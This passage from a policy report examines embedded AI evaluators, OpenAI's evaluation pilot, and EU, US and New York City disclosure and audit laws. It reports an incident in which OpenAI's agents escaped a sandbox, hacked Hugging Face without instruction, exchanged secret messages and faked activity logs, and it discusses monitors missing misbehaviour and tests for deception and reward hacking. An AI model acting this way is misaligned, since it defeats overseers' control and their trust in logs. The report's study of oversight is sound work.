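The redaction term was also very broad, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, including any evidence of the company's mistakes. The public had to rely on OpenAI to use the term sparingly. OpenAI could fairly reply that it gave outsiders access within weeks of an embarrassing failure. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could avoid some of these problems by signing contracts with evaluators and setting up their accounts before anything goes wrong.

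### What the companies promised in September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since a receptionist and a head of safety are both employees. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to make it precise in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

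1. Evaluators should be independent and control what their reports say. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should let in several organisations with different expertise, and allow them to say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. The company may ask for redactions for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
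4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who tested the face-classifying programs, and the philosopher Seth Lazar, so support for these conditions isn't limited to people who worry about catastrophic risks. The signatories also include leaders of Transluce and other evaluation groups, who would benefit if companies had to give them access and someone guaranteed their funding. That is a reason to scrutinize the fourth condition, but it's hard to see how an evaluator could be credible without something like it.

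The fifth condition is demanding, but it could still leave out what a critic of a company's ethics most wants to see. A company may keep its own safety staff out of commercial discussions. If managers relaxed a safeguard to keep users on the app longer and didn't tell the risk team why, an evaluator with the same access as that team wouldn't learn the reason either.

Evaluators also need to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. This gives everyone a clear question and makes it harder to write a vague report. But a company would have little reason to make a claim it expects to fail. If OpenAI never claims that its age-prediction program is equally accurate for every group of adults, an evaluator who checks only OpenAI's claims won't test whether it is. Evaluators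 would need the ability to add their own claims.

### The argument about publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, which were still changing quickly, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of the final terms.

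The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can let an evaluator write any conclusion she likes and still remove the evidence for it on the grounds that it is secret. The evaluator would have editorial independence in a narrow sense, but readers could not judge whether she was right.

The companies also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. The delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, like the misclassified agents at Anthropic. It makes much less sense for a finding of unfair treatment, because the people affected could protect themselves sooner if they knew.

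Charnock and colleagues discuss the companies' legal worries more frankly than most supporters of embedded evaluation. An evaluator's files could end up in court, as happened when a federal court made Capital One, an American bank, hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They note that if evaluations stay voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

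One remedy they suggest, an exit clause that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, seems a mistake. A company could stay when the results were good and leave when they were bad, and the published evaluations would then be as misleading as drug trials that are published only when favourable. If companies insist on such a clause, evaluators should at least be free to announce that a company has used it.

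### Three dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

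The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts may be partly true, because someone whose job is to inform evaluators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it. OpenAI holds the records that might settle the matter.

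Whoever is right, the episode matters for embedded evaluation because interviews are useful only if employees feel safe answering questions. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them in a dispute involving an evaluator, has good reason to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on exactly what employees may discuss with evaluators.

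### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The evaluators get, depending on what each evaluation needs, some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

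| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and also publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Sets its own priorities within that run, and can query versions of the model and see monitoring records |
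| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, and a public report that covers only released models |

Apollo Research's effort is much larger than the August investigation. If its six people work full-time, they will put in a combined 24 months of work, compared with 18 days for the whole August team. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the organization's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

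The terms on interviews are much tighter. According to NPR, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So an employee who wanted to report a problem without managers knowing couldn't do it through Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

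Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is defensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to reveal its reasons and motives, which an evaluator can rarely detect in a model. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

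Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, replied that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the credible evaluators and worthwhile investigations, which nobody forced OpenAI to accept, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

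The best evidence on this point comes from Transluce, one of the evaluators, which has no obvious reason to understate its access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. So OpenAI hasn't yet kept the September promise, although the pilot could still be a step towards keeping it. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

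OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House, in which six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's separate pledge. If a company met the accord's deadline, the public would still know little about how closely anyone had looked, because a company can hire an auditor without giving her anything like an employee's access.

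### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and it must also approve each member of Transluce's team. The second power has a precedent in nuclear inspections. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But an AI company, unlike a country under inspection, can choose a friendlier evaluator and decide whether to invite it back.

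Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce still depends on OpenAI's goodwill, because the fuller assessment planned for 2027 requires OpenAI's agreement. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle if it wants access again.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to make improvements. This work may well make the models safer, but the public should count it as technical help for OpenAI, not as an independent check on it.

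Anthropic's arrangements are with METR and the consulting firm Accenture. A large consultancy can supply far more people than a small non-profit and has long experience of handling clients' secrets. But it may have other business with AI companies, and the September letter would rule out an evaluator for which that business was significant.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against such pressures. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms after Enron collapsed. They urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, companies could pay into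 a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators and pay them from it. A company would then be less able to reward a favourable report or punish a critical one, though it could still refuse to take part unless the law required it to.

Deep access also tends to reduce the number of critics. Few organisations have the staff and security to work inside OpenAI, and those that do must accept its terms. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with many more outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. The signatories of the September letter want both, and say embedded evaluation should add to, not replace, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

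### From a finding to a public report

The terms of the pilot can stop a finding at several points. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo that a monitor regularly misses one kind of misbehaviour. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they discuss it. Apollo then needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as logs that show the missed cases. When Apollo writes up the finding, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including those logs. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

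Readers might therefore learn that the monitor has a serious gap and that Apollo has evidence they can't see. That is much better than silence, but other experts couldn't reanalyse the logs the way people reanalysed ProPublica's data, and would have to trust Apollo's judgement. The more a report leaves out, the more its value depends on who chose the evaluator and what the evaluator has to lose.

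Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which are a large part of the reason for letting evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

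The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee is independent but belongs to the foundation's own board, so no outside body hears the final appeal. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They also recommend continuous evaluation, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a published response from the company to each set of recommendations.

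Companies may still agree to publish uncomfortable findings. NPR mentions a METR report from November about how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for regulation. Outsiders couldn't have measured that use from Claude's answers. The report gave critics something definite to argue about, even though they couldn't inspect the underlying records.

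So far, though, the embedded work at both companies has concerned whether AI systems might escape control, deceive their makers or evade monitoring. None of OpenAI's four assessments is about whether ChatGPT treats women and men alike, which users' ages its age-prediction program gets wrong, or why managers chose a particular policy. Charnock and colleagues chose to focus on the risks of companies' internal use of AI, partly because these risks are urgent, and want later evaluations to cover more. Brundage and colleagues already say auditors should examine harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

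The same arrangements would also work well for questions of fairness. An evaluator at OpenAI could rerun the company's study of gender stereotypes on a fresh sample of stored chats, using her own definition of a harmful stereotype, and give the public an independent check on the result. This would probably expose fewer trade secrets than the work Apollo and METR are already doing, because she wouldn't need to know how OpenAI trains its models.

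## What must companies reveal by law, and to whom?

OpenAI decides which evaluators may enter its offices and what they may examine there, but a law can take away some of that control. Since 2024, the EU and several American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to reveal some of what they know, though much of this information goes only to officials. The new American laws on the most advanced models also concern catastrophes rather than how a chatbot treats its users.

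### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act goes furthest towards letting officials inspect a model themselves. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data, such as the one OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra.

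Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their makers must test the models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident can be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a chatbot's answers led to unlawful discrimination against women, its maker might have to report the discrimination. None of the American laws on advanced models requires companies to report such breaches.

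A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models before release and promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They publish summaries of their safety documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

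These are strong powers, but Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the same article lets the EU share this information with other countries' regulators under confidentiality agreements. An American official might therefore learn of Commission findings that are withheld from European users. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is not entirely clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

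### Can researchers demand a chatbot's data?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to some of a company's internals. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as "very large". A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The researcher must publish her results free of charge.

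The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of what researchers might request, including data on recommendations, content moderation and tests of new features. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

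The Act was not written with chatbots in mind. It probably covers a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, as Grok is on X. A separate product such as ChatGPT comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but designating ChatGPT as a search engine might not cover conversations in which it doesn't run a search.

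If Article 40 covered ordinary conversations, a researcher could ask for data drawn from stored chats to check OpenAI's study of gender stereotypes, and OpenAI could not pick a friendlier researcher instead.

### California lets companies write their own standards

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from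 models it uses internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evades control. A company could meet every duty in the law without disclosing that its chatbot gives women worse advice than men.

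Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone.

California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety, but a company must follow the framework it has published. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue a company that departs from its framework, so critics can treat the framework as a binding commitment. The California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists several late changes that weakened the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

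The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI's description seems closer to the text of the law, under which the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power to inspect companies. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

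California legislators are addressing some harms to users separately. Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026) reports that SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, would impose new safeguards on chatbots used by children. As of 3 September, the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

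The statute lists four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, although OpenAI did lose control |
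| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

California's AI law doesn't require companies to report a model's deception if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not trying to make them deceive OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion.

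Writing in July, they were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigators later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so the case for deception is stronger now than when the state official spoke.

The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this breach, with no injuries and limited financial harm, a long way from the disasters the law describes. But the fact that a large group of agents hacked a company without being told to might be good evidence that worse could happen. Goyal and colleagues say flatly that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, but it seems more accurate to say that it arguably did not. The attorney general has since announced an investigation.

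SB 53 lets a company stay silent about an incident until it knows whether the model was deceptive and how dangerous it is. This is a fault in the law, because the company often has to investigate before it can tell, and a reporting duty should help officials find out.

Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little information. Companies must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have wanted to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had and how quickly OpenAI noticed. They propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if no one has been hurt.

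California legislators had considered a wider duty to report incidents, but late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York's bill covered events with only the potential for serious harm, San Francisco Public Press noted in September 2025 in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York then adopted California's definition.

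OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, warned that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but said that such rules may also be necessary. The law's current revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups.

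### New York, Illinois and compulsory audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes two important differences: companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. Those rules could make companies' reports more informative without a new statute. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The final version dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

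Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (28 October 2026) describes new laws in Illinois, Virginia and California. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires the most advanced AI companies to undergo an annual independent audit, and it includes rules on what auditors can see and what companies must publish. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors but imposes no requirements on companies, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits.

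A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require more. Each year, an outside auditor would check whether the largest companies had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the assessment, so the assessment would fill the biggest gap in SB 53.

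The bill would also settle several questions that OpenAI's pilot left to negotiation:

- Auditors would get timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, though the company could make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking.
- The auditor and the company could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the results.
- A licensed assessor would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any material limits on access.
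- The company would publish a redacted version of the annual audit, and an official in the Commerce Department would receive an unredacted copy.

The company would still choose and pay its auditor, but it would have to report more kinds of incidents than California requires. A loss of control would count even if it hurt nobody, so the Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

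According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress would replace three similar laws with one that has stronger checks, but supporters of the state laws have a reason to hesitate, because states could not go further if the federal law proved too weak. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and records no later action. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

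Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports on AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026 under which the state would assign evaluators to the largest companies. This would keep those companies from picking friendly auditors, a problem the FRONTIER Act only partly addresses. For now, an AI company's promise to hire outside auditors under the White House accord is voluntary.

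### New York City's experience with bias audits

The best-studied audit law, New York City's Local Law 144, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

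The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The audit must give such ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it need not cover age or disability.

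The calculation requires records of how the tool treated people, which the employer or its vendor holds, but not access to the tool's code or weights. The result is weak evidence of whether the tool picks the right people. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.75, or 0.40, has met its duty under that law and can keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

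Lucas Wright and colleagues studied compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool. Others may have used one and decided the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer that says its recruiters make the final decision can often conclude it has nothing to publish. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how the recruiters use the tool, so applicants, whom the law was meant to inform, can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

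Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. It didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, vendors and auditors worked this out among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, and a legal duty to commission an audit is of limited use if the auditor can't make a vendor hand over its records.

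In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Marissa Gerchick and colleagues examined the audits that companies published and found problems with the underlying data. Candidates often don't state their race or sex, and an auditor can leave those people out of the ratios. In some circumstances, the city's rules also let employers rely on test data or on data pooled from several employers. A pooled ratio of 0.95 across 20 companies could hide a ratio of 0.60 at one of them, and the published summary would falsely reassure people applying to that company.

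Enforcement has been weak too. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day can count as a separate violation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

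CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites Local Law 144 as an example of an audit requirement with too narrow a scope. Newer laws risk the same problem. Under both SB 53 and Local Law 144, the company first decides whether an incident or a tool falls within the definition, and outsiders have no good way to dispute that decision. A better hiring law would require employers that use any automated screening to disclose this publicly and explain why they think an audit is unnecessary.

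### Employees who report risks

Employees can see internals that no law makes a company disclose, so legally protecting employees who report problems is another way to get information out. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and usually share reports with directors every quarter.

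These protections are useful, but they cover few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but not necessarily of conduct that is dangerous and legal. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that such late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

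SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was in a dispute over communications with METR. Whatever the facts of his dismissal, SB 53 gives employees little reassurance that they can speak frankly to an evaluator their company has invited in.

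The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go to the press in limited circumstances, such as when officials have failed to act. In the United States, the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, and the official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. According to DLA Piper, a separate draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law related to AI.

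Unlike SB 53's protections, the draft federal clause could cover a report that a model illegally discriminates. But much of the conduct that people criticise as unethical in AI is legal, so an employee who reported that managers had relaxed a safeguard to keep users chatting for longer might have no protection under any of these American laws.

### Should the public know, or only officials?

The table separates what each law makes companies disclose to the public from what it makes them disclose to particular recipients. Illinois's law is broadly similar to California's but adds audits.

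| Law | What the company must provide | Who else receives information | What the public sees | Protection for secrets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, a training data summary, and for the riskiest models, risk reports and serious incidents | AI Office, and companies that build on the model | Summary of training data | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
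| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data for research on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Researchers' findings | Company can ask a regulator to change the request | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | Framework and model reports | Redactions, and no public access to incident reports | $1 million per violation |
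| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and model reports | Redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Annual bias audit and notices | Job candidates | Summary of audit results | Publishes only the summary | $500, then $1,500 for later violations |
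| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Framework, model reports, audits, assessments, incidents | Commerce Department, and some reports to attorneys general | Framework, model reports and redacted audit | Redactions, with unredacted copies for the Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day for most duties |

Officials can receive details that would be dangerous to publish, such as a flaw that a company hasn't fixed. Unlike readers of a system card, they can also compel a company to act. Companies may be more candid if their reports won't be published immediately. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments could sometimes accept anonymous or combined reports to encourage candor.

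But confidential reporting works only if the officials understand and use the information. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report is much less useful if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, and they criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can share. They also observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies. These people could ask their questions only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to publish an account.

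California keeps incident reports secret on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is persuasive in the first few weeks but much less so a year later, when the company has fixed the problem. Yet SB 53 never requires the state to release a report. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor an annual summary with anonymised totals. So few companies train models large enough for the law to cover that the totals will either be too vague to be useful or make it easy to guess which company they describe. Publishing each report after a fixed delay, with any remaining secrets removed, would protect the response and still let critics learn from the incident.

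The case for informing the public is even stronger on questions of fairness, because error rates for each group of users reveal little that needs to stay secret. Officials could check the published figures against the underlying records. Local Law 144 makes employers publish figures but gives nobody an effective way to verify them. The AI Act gives officials the power to check, but it doesn't require companies to publish how their models treat different groups.

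## Does outside scrutiny make companies change their systems?

Laws that make companies publish audits or report incidents rely on companies behaving better once other people know what they have done. For that to happen, someone has to find a fault, and others have to be able to confirm it. The finding then has to reach people the company can't easily ignore, such as regulators, large customers or the press. Finally, the company has to change the system rather than dispute the finding or tune the product to pass that one test.

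Access to internals mostly helps people find and confirm faults. It doesn't give anyone power over the company, so better access could produce better evidence without changing the system.

### Naming some companies and not others

The best evidence that publicity makes companies change their systems comes from tests of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru found that products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, and the press reported them in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

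| Error rate | All faces, May 2017 | All faces, August 2018 | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM took 66 days and the other two took about six months. IBM's program still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, but each company had cut its errors most for the group it had misclassified most often.

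Amazon's and Kairos's results in 2018 looked much like those of the named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving as fast as the named companies, Amazon and Kairos should have done well too. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. These facts make it likely that the publicity had an effect.

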